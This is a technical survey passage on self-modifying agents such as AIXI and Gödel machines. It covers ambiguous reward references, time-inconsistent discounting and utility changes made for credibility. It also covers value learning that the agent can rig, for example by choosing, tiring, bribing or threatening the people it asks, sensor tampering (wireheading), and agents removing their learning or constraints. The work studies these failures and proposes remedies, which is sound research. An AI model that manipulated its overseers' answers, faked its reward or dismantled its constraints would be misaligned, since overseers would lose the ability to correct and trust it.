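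A hypothetical robot can either keep working and collect a total of 6 on its reward wire, or switch itself off and hand its tools to a successor with a new wire. The successor can earn 10 for either the old wire or the new one, which leaves 2 for the other. The robot can give it one of two programs. The first is an exact copy of the robot's own, whose goal is to maximise "my rewards". When the successor runs this program, the phrase refers to the new wire. The second program is the same except that it refers explicitly to the old wire.

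| Option | Total on the old wire | Total on the new wire |
|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 6 | – |
| Build an exact copy | 2 | 10 |
| Build the altered successor | 10 | 2 |

If "my inputs" means the old wire, the robot values the altered successor at 10, its present work at 6 and the copy at 2. It refuses to build the copy, although the copy has the same program as the robot. If "my inputs" means whatever the robot's continuation receives, the robot values the copy at 10 and the altered successor at 2, so it builds the copy.

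Copying a program that contains the word "my" may not copy its goal, just as a note that says "water my plants" refers to different plants depending on who wrote it. On the old-wire reading, a copy would not preserve the robot's goal, so the robot has to reword the program. On the other reading, the copy preserves the goal and the reworded program doesn't. The robot chooses a successor that serves its goal on both readings, but it keeps its current rule only on the second.

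We can't tell from the robot's past rewards which reading is correct, because they all came through the old wire. AIXI's formula doesn't settle it either, because it has only one input channel, and $r_i$ is the reward that comes through it in cycle $i$. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, each new policy takes over the history of the last one and keeps receiving percepts through the same channel, so the same rewards count under both readings. If the robot built a copy and didn't switch itself off, even "my continuation" would be ambiguous, and we would have to decide whether to count the rewards of one machine, the other or both.

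Requiring a proof before each rewrite, as a Gödel machine does, doesn't remove the ambiguity. The machine may be able to prove that the altered successor is better if its axioms define utility as the total on the old wire, or that the copy is better if they define it as what the continuation receives. Both proofs would be correct, but the designers couldn't learn from either one which definition they should have used.

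Wei Dai made a more general form of this point on the SL4 mailing list in October 2004, while discussing whether a Gödel machine could safely rewrite its verifier, the part that checks proofs. Yudkowsky's reply (2004), *Re: A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, quotes him at length. Yudkowsky had suggested handling changes to the verifier separately from other changes. Dai thought carefully chosen axioms would be enough. They could allow the machine to prove a new verifier better than the old one only if the new one accepted exactly the same proofs but worked faster.

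Dai accepted that a machine of this kind would miss any improvement it couldn't prove from its axioms. It also couldn't fix errors in the axioms, such as a carelessly defined utility function. Dai didn't see how anyone could define a safe utility function for a general AI, and he called this a problem "inherited from AIXI" that Schmidhuber didn't seem to address.

Yudkowsky agreed that this was the central problem of making AI friendly, though he thought it unfair to criticize Schmidhuber for it unless he planned to build the machine. He was more doubtful about Dai's axioms. A shortcut for estimating expected utility might work only some of the time, so the machine would have to prove that the shortcut was *probably* worth using. Yudkowsky knew of no formal system for such proofs, and said that proofs about the expected utility of a program that rewrites other programs would be harder still.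 The exchange is informal and neither of them proved anything, but it distinguishes preserving the machine's standard of proof from giving it the right utility function. Dai's restriction might keep that standard the same through every rewrite even if the utility function in the axioms were wrong.

### A moving horizon

"The next three cycles" also changes its meaning as time passes. Suppose an agent at time 1 counts rewards up to time 3, and at time 2 it counts rewards up to time 4. At time 2 it will have to choose between "take", which pays 1 at time 3, and "wait", which pays 5 at time 4. (The example is invented.)

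| | Value of "take" | Value of "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Judged at time 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Judged at time 2 | 1 | 5 |

At time 1 the agent wants its later self to take the reward of 1, but the later self will wait for the reward of 5. If the agent foresees this, it would give up as much as 1 to bind its later self. The later self would consider this a very bad trade, since it would lose 4.

If an agent with a moving horizon does nothing, its successor will have a different standard, so the agent has to modify itself to prevent this. If we define the goal as just "reward", the agent and its successor share it. If we also include the weight on each cycle, the goal changes every time the horizon moves, and only a successor with a fixed horizon would preserve it.

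Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out which sets of weights avoid the problem. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that the agent at time $k$ gives to a reward at time $t$. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \qquad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

The weights at any later time must be the original weights multiplied by a positive constant. The constant doesn't matter, because it leaves the order of the values unchanged.

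In the example, the agent at time 1 assigns weights of 1 and 0 to times 3 and 4. At time 2, it assigns them weights of 1 and 1, which can't be obtained by multiplying the first pair by a constant.

The condition is necessary because selves that weight rewards in different ratios will disagree about some choices between an earlier reward and a later one. Suppose one self gives the earlier reward 1.5 times the weight of the later one, and another gives it twice the weight. If the later reward is 1.8 times as large, the first self prefers the later reward and the second prefers the earlier one.

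These ratios occur in hyperbolic discounting, where a reward's weight is, for example, 1/(1 + delay). With delays of one and two cycles, the weights are 1/2 and 1/3, a ratio of 1.5. One cycle later, they are 1 and 1/2, a ratio of 2. Hyperbolic discounting would explain why, as Lattimore and Hutter mention, many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but reverse this preference after 30 days, when they could have the $100 immediately.

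Two common schemes satisfy the condition. A fixed lifetime does because the last cycle that counts is the same at every age. Hutter's one-line formula for AIXI with a fixed $m$ uses this scheme, but the designers have to choose the lifetime in advance. Geometric discounting, with weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, works because moving forward a cycle divides all the remaining weights by 0.9. It is the only consistent scheme if the weight of a reward depends only on how far away it is, a result that Lattimore and Hutter trace to the economist Robert Strotz.

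Small violations of the condition, such as rounding errors, do little damage. Lattimore and Hutter prove a limit on how much the agent at time 1 can lose through later changes of plan, and the limit shrinks as the differences between successive sets of weights shrink. Game-playing programs that look a fixed number of moves ahead violate the condition by more, but this seems to hurt their play only rarely, probably because few games keep offering a slightly better prize for waiting.

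*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes time inconsistency to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. This fits an agent that keeps planning to collect a prize in the next cycle and never does, but an agent can also anticipate its actions perfectly and still wish it could change them.

Lattimore and Hutter treat such an agent as a series of players in a game, one for each cycle, each with its own weights. In one example, the first player weights the rewards in the first three cycles at 2, 1 and 2, and the second player weights the rewards in the last two of those cycles at 3 and 1.

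| Outcome | Rewards in cycles 1, 2 and 3 | Value to the first player | Value to the second player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| Continue, then take the early prize | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue, then hold out | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first player would most like to continue and have the second player hold out, which would give it 9. But it can see that the second player would take the early prize and leave it with 5, so it stops at once and gets 8. Being able to bind the second player is therefore worth up to 1. The first player still has a reason to modify itself, even though foresight lets it avoid getting 5.

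Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under mild assumptions, there is always a policy from which no player would want to deviate alone. There may be several such policies, and their values can differ, which Lattimore and Hutter consider another reason to use time-consistent weights.

### When others can read the agent

The shopkeeper who made herself chase thieves gained because the thieves knew she would chase them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, discuss many cases of this kind for an artificial general intelligence (AGI). They take up Omohundro's exception for agents that want to make their threats credible and ask how far it extends.

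Miller and colleagues think an agent will usually gain from changing its utility function, judged by its current one, only if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its utility function.

One objection is that the agent would never need to change its utility function. If a new function would lead to better behaviour by the old standard, the agent could keep the old function and just adopt that behaviour. One reply is that the behaviour may include the change itself. For example, a villain with a brain scanner might threaten to destroy everything the agent values unless its utility function changes. No behaviour that leaves the function alone would satisfy him.

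Promises are a less exotic case. In one of their games, an AGI wants Alice to be nice and promises to reward her if she is. To use invented payoffs, suppose her being nice is worth 5 to the AGI and giving the reward would lower its utility by 2. Once Alice has been nice, the AGI gets 5 if it keeps the reward and 3 if it gives it to her, so it would break its promise. Alice foresees this, so she isn't nice and the AGI gets 0. If the AGI visibly gives itself a penalty of 10 for breaking promises, Alice can trust it, so she is nice and gets her reward. By its old utility function, the AGI therefore gains 3 from becoming an agent that would keep its promise.

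Goal preservation holds in this example, even though the successor has a different utility function. The successor can even hate something the original likes. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies. It changes itself to hate green paperclips and makes this known. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which increases the total number of paperclips.

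Being able to bind oneself isn't always an advantage when others can do it too. For example, two agents might have to split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that visibly and enormously dislikes getting less than $80 can expect to get $80 from an ordinary opponent. But if both agents have this dislike, they both get nothing.

Suppose ordinary agents split the money evenly with each other, and let $q$ be the probability that the opponent is committed to $80. A committed agent expects $80(1-q)$ and an ordinary agent expects $50(1-q) + 20q$, so committing is better as long as $q$ is below 0.6. If agents keep switching to whichever type does better, they will settle at 60% committed, with everyone expecting $32. Each change of utility function benefits the agent that makes it, but they would have got $50 each if nobody had been able to change.

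More honesty can also leave an agent worse off. In another example, an AGI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows it's strong goes away, one who knows it's weak destroys it, and one who can't tell raids the fields. An agent known to be incapable of lying would announce a strong castle, so its silence would reveal a weak one. If a raid lowers the agent's utility by 2 and losing the castle lowers it by 10, the honest agent loses 5 on average. An agent known to be capable of lying can't convince anyone of anything, so it is always raided and loses 2. It has no reason to make itself honest unless a raid lowers its utility by more than half as much as losing the castle does.

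Other agents also have to believe that the change is real and permanent. The agent would do best by its old utility function if it only pretended to change, or if it hid a program to restore that function later. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake, and the changed agent to search itself for any hidden program, since it no longer wants to go back. These precautions use resources, which makes the change less attractive.

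A series of changes can defeat the original goal even if each change serves the goal the agent has at the time. Miller and colleagues imagine an alliance between a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser. To create trust, both change their utility functions to give equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks, each expecting to get more of what it originally wanted. A powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its utility function. Under their shared utility function, the thumbtacks gained by cooperating outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree, and the former paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips.

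At the first change, the paperclip maximiser could have protected itself by adding a clause against accepting any later change that was worse by its original utility function. But its ally might then trust it less, because the clause gives paperclips a special status that thumbtacks don't have. If the third agent was very unlikely to appear, leaving the clause out could still have been the better choice by the original standard. Suppose the alliance raises the expected number of paperclips from 100 to 150, apart from a 1% chance of ending up with none. The expected number is still 148.5. Goal preservation is a claim about what the agent expects when it chooses its successor, so it is compatible with losing the goal completely in some possible futures.

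Miller and colleagues consider an extreme case in which many AGIs with the same technology compete for resources, don't coordinate, and die if they fall slightly behind. An agent that gives more weight to being a good ally or a dangerous enemy gets more resources, so the survivors give nearly all their weight to influencing others. Their utility functions might become almost identical, though Miller and colleagues stress that this is only a possibility. There may be no single best function, for example if aggressive agents do well only among passive ones. Miller and colleagues expect a former paperclip maximiser to keep at least a little weight on paperclips, because it would probably have added a clause that allowed only changes that increase the expected number of paperclips. The clause would still allow it to give up almost all of that weight, since it would make more paperclips by surviving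 and making a few than by dying.

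## What changes when the agent learns its utility function from its observations?

The café robot that read a message and raised the probability of its tea function from 0.5 to 0.9 was learning what to value. Such learning could help designers who can't write down the right utility function. In *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), Soares imagines a superintelligent system told to cure cancer. It will do what its program specifies, which may not be what its designers meant. If the system could learn what they meant, they wouldn't have to specify everything in advance.

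But an agent's actions affect what it observes. If its observations determine its values, it can influence the values it will have.

### Dewey's value learner

The LessWrong entry *Value learning* compares Dewey's agent, with its probability distribution over a pool of utility functions, to AIXI. In the notation used so far, the agent chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h_m} P(h_m \mid h\,a)\, \sum_{u} P(u \mid h_m)\, u(h_m)$$

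Here $h$ is the history so far and $h_m$ is a complete history, ending at the last cycle that counts. The first sum averages over the futures that could follow action $a$. The second averages over the utility functions, weighting each by the probability it would have at the end of that future.

A reward-maximiser is the special case where the pool contains only one function, the total reward. Dewey's agent can instead treat a reward as evidence. If people reward it whenever the floor is clean, a function that assigns utility to clean floors becomes more probable. That function assigns no utility to faking a reward while the floor stays dirty.

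Whether the agent would still fake the reward depends on $P(u \mid h_m)$, the learning rule that the designers write instead of the utility function. If a faked reward changes the probabilities as much as a real one, the agent can use it to make an easily satisfied utility function look right. Everitt and Hutter therefore say that value learning may or may not avoid wireheading.

### To ask or to rig the answer

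In an invented example, utility functions A and B are equally likely to be the right one. Serving A yields 10 if A is right, serving B yields 2 if B is right, and serving the wrong one yields 0. The agent can act at once, ask someone who knows which is right, or ask in a way that guarantees the answer "A".

The agent does best by asking honestly, because it then serves whichever function is right and expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If it acts at once, it serves A and expects 0.5 × 10 = 5. If it rigs the answer, it also serves A and is right half the time, so it again expects 5.

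This calculation treats the right function as a fact that only an honest answer reveals. An agent could instead score each outcome by whichever function it ends up with. After a rigged answer, it would be certain of A and would score the outcome at 10. It would give up as much as 4 to rig the answer instead of asking honestly.

An agent could also score everything by its present mixture, half of A plus half of B. Serving A is then worth 5 and serving B is worth 1, whatever the answer turns out to be. If the agent asks honestly, its later self will serve B half the time, so asking is worth only 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, and the agent would rather serve A without asking.

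| How the agent scores outcomes | Act at once | Ask honestly | Rig the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the right function, treated as an unknown fact | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| By the function it ends up with | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| By its present mixture | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The agent that manipulates what it learns about its utility function resembles the hedonistic agent, and the one that avoids learning about it resembles the realistic agent whose utility function is the mixture.

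Dewey's formula uses the probabilities at the end of the history, so it gives either the first row or the second. If the learning rule makes A certain after any answer of "A", rigging is worth 10. If the rule treats a rigged answer as uninformative, the probability of A stays at 0.5 and rigging is worth 5. The history includes the agent's own actions, so the rule can in principle account for rigging, but someone has to design it to do so.

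### Motivated value selection

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, uses the term motivated value selection for cases where an agent's present values lead it to manipulate the process that selects its future ones. His examples show how hard this might be to prevent. An agent that learns values by asking people questions could choose whom to ask, wait until that person was tired, use ambiguous words, or pick hypothetical cases that tend to produce the answer it wanted. It could also bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and answer itself.

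His main example is an agent that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and assigns each a 0.5 probability of being right. If the agent scores actions by its current mixture of utility functions, it avoids asking which is right, for the same reason as the agent in the table. Scoring actions by its later values fixes this but leaves another problem.

Suppose the agent already knows that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and get a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split, so it will cause three deaths and get a utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It therefore avoids asking. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and it would choose to ask.

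Ordinary beliefs don't work like this. If a rational agent knows that it will believe something tomorrow, it should believe it today, and it can't expect new evidence to shift its probabilities in a particular direction. Armstrong requires the same of values and calls the requirement conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function $u$ and every action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(u \text{ is right} \mid a)\big] = P(u \text{ is right})$$

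An honest question can satisfy this, since moving from 0.5 to 0 or 1 with equal probability leaves the average at 0.5. If an agent knew the answer would be "cake", it would have to value cake already.

The condition isn't strong enough, though. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and doesn't yet know which is the easy one but will find out before it acts. If it doesn't ask which thing is right, it will make three of the easy one, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will be told that the hard one is right, and will make one of those, worth 1. It therefore prefers not to ask, even though the probability that cake is right averages 0.5 whether it asks or not.

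Armstrong proposes requiring the equation to hold given any fact, such as "cake is the easy one". The agent then can't benefit from linking its values to facts. He doesn't know how to build such an agent in general, and says the stronger condition may be too strict to be useful.

As an alternative, he extends his method of utility indifference to changes of values. When the agent switches from $u$ to $v$, its new utility function is

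$$v - \mathbb{E}(v \mid \text{switch}) + \mathbb{E}(u \mid \text{no switch})$$

plus constants from earlier switches. If the agent expects 10 from keeping $u$ and 2 from adopting $v$, it subtracts 2 and adds 10, so it expects 10 in either case. It has no reason to encourage or prevent the switch, and Armstrong proves that it pursues $u$ fully until the switch and $v$ fully afterwards. It also gives no weight beforehand to what it will value later, so it would ruin its prospects under $v$ for a tiny gain under $u$.

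### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, put the problem in a general form. Their agent learns a reward function while it is already acting on what it has learnt. A reward function $R$ gives a number to every complete history, so it plays the part that a utility function has played so far. A learning process is a rule $P(R \mid h_n)$ that gives each reward function a probability after the complete history $h_n$. The average reward function after that history is

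$$e(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n)\, R$$

The process is *unriggable* if, after every partial history $h_m$, the expected value of this average is the same for every policy $\pi$:

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi)\, e(h_n) \quad \text{does not depend on } \pi$$

In other words, the agent can't push what it learns in any direction on average. This is close to conservation of expected ethics.

The process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment determines the right reward function, perhaps with some randomness, and the agent only finds out about the environment. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that gives reward functions probabilities in each environment $\mu$, such that

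$$P(R \mid h_n) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n)$$

The agent's actions can change what it discovers about $\mu$, but they can't change which reward function goes with $\mu$.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who will become a banker or a doctor, and who adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks. The same learning rule has different properties depending on what the child believes about its parents:

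- If both parents are sure to give the same answer, but the child doesn't know which, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable but influenceable. Each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", so the choice of parent makes no difference on average. But when the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", no single reward function is right for that environment, because the child's choice of parent determines the result.
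- If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child simply chooses its reward function by choosing a parent.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still give the agent bad incentives. In another example, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward of 1 if it wins. Before the flip, the agent can reverse the reward so that it gets 1 if its opponent wins. The chance of ending up with a reward for white winning is 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning. If the agent wins 60% of the games it tries to win and can lose whenever it likes, reversing the reward raises its expected reward from 0.6 to 1.

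Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a larger set of environments, that has the same percept probabilities and the same average reward function after every history. The same policies are therefore optimal under both. However, the new reward functions can be strange. For the child with four equally likely combinations, in one such process the correct reward function when both parents would answer "banker" is 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function. The environment fixes this reward function, but the parents would not recognise it as their advice.

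Riggable processes have a more serious fault. Suppose that being a banker is worth 10 by the banker function, being a doctor is worth 1 by the doctor function, and asking the mother costs 1. The child who knows that she will say "banker" asks her and gets 9, because asking the father would lead to a reward of 1. But asking her is worse by both functions: it gives 9 instead of 10 by the banker function, and 0 instead of 1 by the doctor function. (In this simple version, each function gives the same reward whichever parent the child asks, apart from the cost.)

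Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and they prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never does it. They also prove that for any riggable process, we can change the reward functions, while keeping the structure of the process the same, so that the optimal agent does. A riggable process may therefore work acceptably with one set of reward functions and fail with another.

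### Learning what the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues propose using a counterfactual to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If we tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone will write on a piece of paper in an hour, it can write the function itself. If we tell it to maximise the function that someone *would have written* if we hadn't turned the agent on, writing on the paper doesn't change which function it should maximise. To formalise this, the designers choose a default policy and define the right reward function as the one the agent would have learnt by following that policy.

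They tested this in a small grid world. Money lies one step from the agent's starting square, and a stethoscope one step in the opposite direction. The father stands one step away and the mother two. The banker function gives 10 for collecting the money, the doctor function gives 1 for collecting the stethoscope, and each step subtracts 0.1. An agent that hasn't asked anyone gives each function a probability of 0.5.

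The standard agent adopts the first answer it hears. For the counterfactual agent, the default policy is to walk to the mother, so the right utility function is the one she would name. The table gives the values of the policies the agents learnt, and the third column gives the standard agent's score under the mother's answer.

| What the agent believes about the parents | Standard agent, own score | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
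|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both agree, answer unknown | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but can't count the full value of the money until it hears her say it, so it walks to her and back, which takes five steps instead of one. In the second case, it knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it asks neither and takes the money, which it values at half of 10. When all four combinations are equally likely, it asks the father because he is closer, and half the time he disagrees with the mother.

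The comparison assumes that the mother is right, and the designers defined the counterfactual agent's goal the same way. The experiment therefore shows how much is lost through manipulation if the default policy would have led to the right answer, but not how to choose that policy. The designers also have to define terms like "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for the agent to work out what would have happened. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to do most of the work before learning starts.

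### Why a learner may stop learning

A learning process can also fail because the agent removes it. The agent that scores by its present mixture assigns a value of 5 to acting at once and 3 to hearing the honest answer. If it were about to hear the answer, it would give up as much as 2 in value to switch off its ability to learn. This agent is not reflectively consistent, because by its own standard it would do better with a decision rule that never updated its values.

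Everitt and Hutter describe the same problem over many cycles. Let $C_t(u)$ be the probability the agent gives to utility function $u$ in cycle $t$. An agent could maximise the mixture

$$u_t(s) = \sum_u C_t(u)\,u(s)$$

in each cycle, where $s$ is the state of the environment. But $u_t$ changes whenever the agent learns something, and an agent that wants to preserve its present goal has a reason to prevent this. It would avoid evidence, and in the extreme case it would rewrite itself so that it could no longer learn. They cite Soares and the work on self-modification by Everitt and colleagues for this conclusion.

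A commenter in *Value Learners and Wireheading* points out that we call this kind of behaviour forward thinking when we approve of the earlier agent's values, and self-sabotage when we prefer its later ones. Gandhi refuses the pill because he expects it to make his values worse, whereas the learner's designers expect new evidence to improve its values. An agent that scores by its present mixture cannot represent that difference.

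In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) finds the same conflict in agents whose utility function depends on a learnt model of the world. The model is an approximation, so the designers want the agent to update both the model and the utility function as it gets more data and computing power. These updates are part of the agent's definition, not actions it chooses to maximise utility. But the agent may calculate that the updates would lower its utility as measured by the current approximation, and remove them.

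Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. He prefers this name to "motivated value selection" because it covers more cases. For example, an agent that maximises utility subject to a constraint has a reason to remove the constraint.

One of Hibbard's remedies is to separate learning from acting. A first agent observes people talking with many simpler agents, each of which communicates with only one person. It builds a model and reports it, but takes no other action and doesn't predict the effects of its report. He argues that it has no reason to distort the report, because the history that determines its score has already ended. A second agent then uses the model to act. This protects what the first agent learns, but if the second agent must keep learning values while it acts, the conflict can return.

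Another way to remove the conflict is to treat the right utility function as an unknown fact. The agent's goal is then to serve whichever function is right, and this goal stays the same when the probabilities change. Preserving the goal now gives the agent a reason to protect its learning. In the example, the agent values asking at 6 and acting at once at 5, so it would give up as much as 1 to keep its ability to ask.

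This works only if the agent's actions don't affect which function is right. Otherwise, the agent could make an easily satisfied function the right one. Learning must also gain the agent more expected utility than it loses by asking. If asking reduced its utility by 2, the agent would rationally act without asking. Finally, the right function must be among the candidates. If the agent gave B a probability of 0, no answer could persuade it to serve B, and it would have a reason to resist designers who tried to add B later.

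There may also be no fixed fact about a person's values for the agent to learn. A person who asks for career advice may form her preferences partly through the conversation, so that different questions would lead her to different but equally genuine answers. London and Mohseni (2025) argue that the most compelling arguments for maximising expected utility depend on values being stable. In their models, agents that refine their preferences do better, individually and together, than simple expected-utility maximisers. If people's values do change like this, designers still have to decide which changes the agent should follow, even if they call the resulting preferences "evidence".

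### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter try to keep the convenience of rewards while removing the agent's reason to fake them. Their value reinforcement learner uses each reward as evidence about the right utility function. When it receives a reward $r$ in state $s$, it rules out every utility function that doesn't give $s$ a utility of $r$.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that it will actually receive the reward $r$ in state $s$, even if its sensor is lying. $C(u)$ is its prior probability for each utility function, and $C(r \mid s)$ is the total probability of the functions that give $s$ the utility $r$. To value an action, the agent averages over the states it could lead to, then over the rewards it could receive there, and then over the utility functions that each reward leaves open:

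$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} C(u \mid s, r)\,u(s)$$

Learning the utility function from observations changes nothing on its own. After the agent receives a reward of $r$, every remaining utility function gives the state a utility of $r$, so the agent's expected utility is just its expected reward. It therefore has the same reason to tamper with its sensor as an ordinary reward-maximiser.

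Everitt and Hutter therefore allow the agent to take an action only if $B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$ for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ the action could lead to. The probability the agent assigns to receiving each reward must equal the probability implied by its beliefs about the right utility function.

The effect of the restriction follows from Bayes' rule, which gives $C(u \mid s,r) = C(u)\,C(r \mid s,u)/C(r \mid s)$. When $B(r \mid s)$ equals $C(r \mid s)$, the two cancel:

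$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\,C(u \mid s,r) = \sum_r C(u)\,C(r \mid s,u) = C(u)$$

The agent can still learn from the reward it receives, but it can't choose an action that would shift its beliefs in a direction it can predict. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk: deciding to open the fridge shouldn't tell you that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. The value of a permitted action then reduces to

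$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent has nothing to gain by faking it.

In the chess example, the agent assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss as −1, and 1/3 to one that scores it as +1. Both functions score a neutral position as 0.

| Action | Value without the constraint | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | Yes |
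| Lose, honest sensor | −1/3 | Yes |
| Lose and fix the sensor at 1 | 1 | No |

Without the constraint, the agent loses on purpose and treats the faked reward as proof that losing was the goal. The constraint rules out losing on purpose because the agent would be certain to receive a reward of 1, while its beliefs about the right utility function give that reward a probability of only 1/3. The agent prefers the neutral position to the other permitted action.

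Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states, ten possible utility functions and four sensor settings, three of which distorted the reward. The ordinary reward-maximiser always chose the setting that reported the maximum reward of 3. The constrained agent chose only among permitted actions, and in most versions of the simulation none of these distorted the reward.

The designers don't have to list the actions that count as tampering, because the agent can check the constraint using its own beliefs. But Everitt and Hutter make several other assumptions:

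- The two sets of beliefs agree in every state where the sensor is honest.
- At least one action satisfies the constraint.
- The sensor stays honest unless the agent deliberately interferes with it.
- The agent takes only one action and receives only one reward.

The first assumption is demanding. Everitt and Hutter suggest calculating $C$ from $B$ using a few states in which the designers know the sensor is honest, and two such states were enough in the simulation. They leave open how well this would work for larger sets of utility functions, or when no choice of $C$ fits exactly. Applied literally, the constraint would forbid an honest action because one set of beliefs gave a reward a probability of 0.66 and the other 0.67.

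The constraint also still permits some tampering, although it removes the agent's reason to tamper. In the neutral position, both utility functions predict a reward of 0, so the agent is allowed to fix the sensor at 0 there. Everitt and Hutter expect that it usually wouldn't, since tampering takes effort and gains it nothing.

The last assumption leaves out actions the agent could take now to escape the constraint later. If the agent could spend one cycle building a machine that wasn't subject to the constraint, Hibbard's warning about constrained agents would apply. Whether the agent built the machine would depend on how it valued what the machine would do. Everitt and Hutter list an extension to many cycles as the natural next step.

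## Can AIXI represent changes to itself?

In the models of self-modification so far, the agent could rewrite itself because researchers gave it an action for doing so. Hutter's original AIXI has no such action, so instead of asking whether it would replace its program, we can ask what it would expect if someone ran it, or an approximation of it, on a machine that heat, radiation or the agent's own actions could alter.

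### AIXI is not one of its own hypotheses

One of AIXI's hypotheses may be a program that simulates an entire world containing a robot with a computer inside. But the simulated computer can't be running AIXI, because no program can compute AIXI's actions.

AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, is similarly absent from the set of programs it considers. Those programs are at most $l$ bits long and take at most $t$ steps per cycle. Running them all takes about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps, so AIXItl exceeds its own time limit. With $l = 20$ and $t = 1000$, it needs about a billion steps per cycle, about a million times the limit.

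AIXI can learn that its world contains a computer whose output has matched its actions so far. It can also consider the hypothesis that after cycle 100 the environment will ignore its actions and respond to the output of some other program. This is about as close as AIXI can come to representing a change to itself. The other program has to be computable, so AIXI can represent a simpler program taking over, but not a successor that is also AIXI.

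Another difficulty is that this hypothesis and its rival, on which nothing changes at cycle 100, predict the same percepts until then. Unless AIXI has seen something similar happen before, it can distinguish them only by their lengths. Suppose a robot expects a reward of 0.5 in each of the next 100 cycles and can earn an extra 1 by driving through a hot room. The heat would in fact ruin its program and leave it with no reward afterwards. If the hypothesis that describes this is 5 bits longer than its only rival, its probability is 1/33. The expected loss is 50/33, or about 1.5, so the robot stays out. If the hypothesis is 10 bits longer, the expected loss is only about 0.05, so the robot drives in.

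*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) discusses a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where some rooms have enough radiation to flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. The damage is temporary, so the robot has many chances to learn from it. Suppose that cleaning a high-radiation room earns 1, driving into the wall earns 0, and the radiation makes the robot drive into the wall half the time. Working elsewhere earns 0.6.

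If the robot's history records the movements it actually made, AIXI correctly learns that cleaning earns 1 and hitting the wall earns 0. It plans to clean, so it values the room at 1 and goes in, although it earns only 0.5 there on average. More visits don't correct this estimate, because AIXI assumes it will take the best actions later rather than predicting them from its past actions.

Wyeth and Hutter have a patch for this, which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI. In each cycle, the agent recalculates which actions it had intended and uses those as its action history. This makes a fault in the agent appear to be a property of the environment, which AIXI can learn. The radioactive room then looks to the robot like a place where the command "clean" works only half the time, and the robot stays out.

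### The Botworld trade

In 2014, Soares described a game that an agent can win only by changing its own code. The game takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid world where each robot's program is stored in registers that are part of the world. A robot called Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1, and a robot called Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. Rob's score is the total value of what robots in the left cell are carrying after five steps.

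Omega is willing to trade its cargo for Rob's, but only if it can verify in advance that Rob will keep its side of the bargain. It can't simulate a program as large as Rob's, so it reads Rob's first eight registers and looks for one particular, very simple program. To win, Rob has to do the following:

1. Move right, so that Omega can inspect it.
2. Replace the contents of its registers with a program that will drop the cargo on the next step and do nothing else before then.
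3. Drop the cargo, while Omega does the same.
4. Load a new program and pick up Omega's cargo.
5. Return to the left cell with $100.

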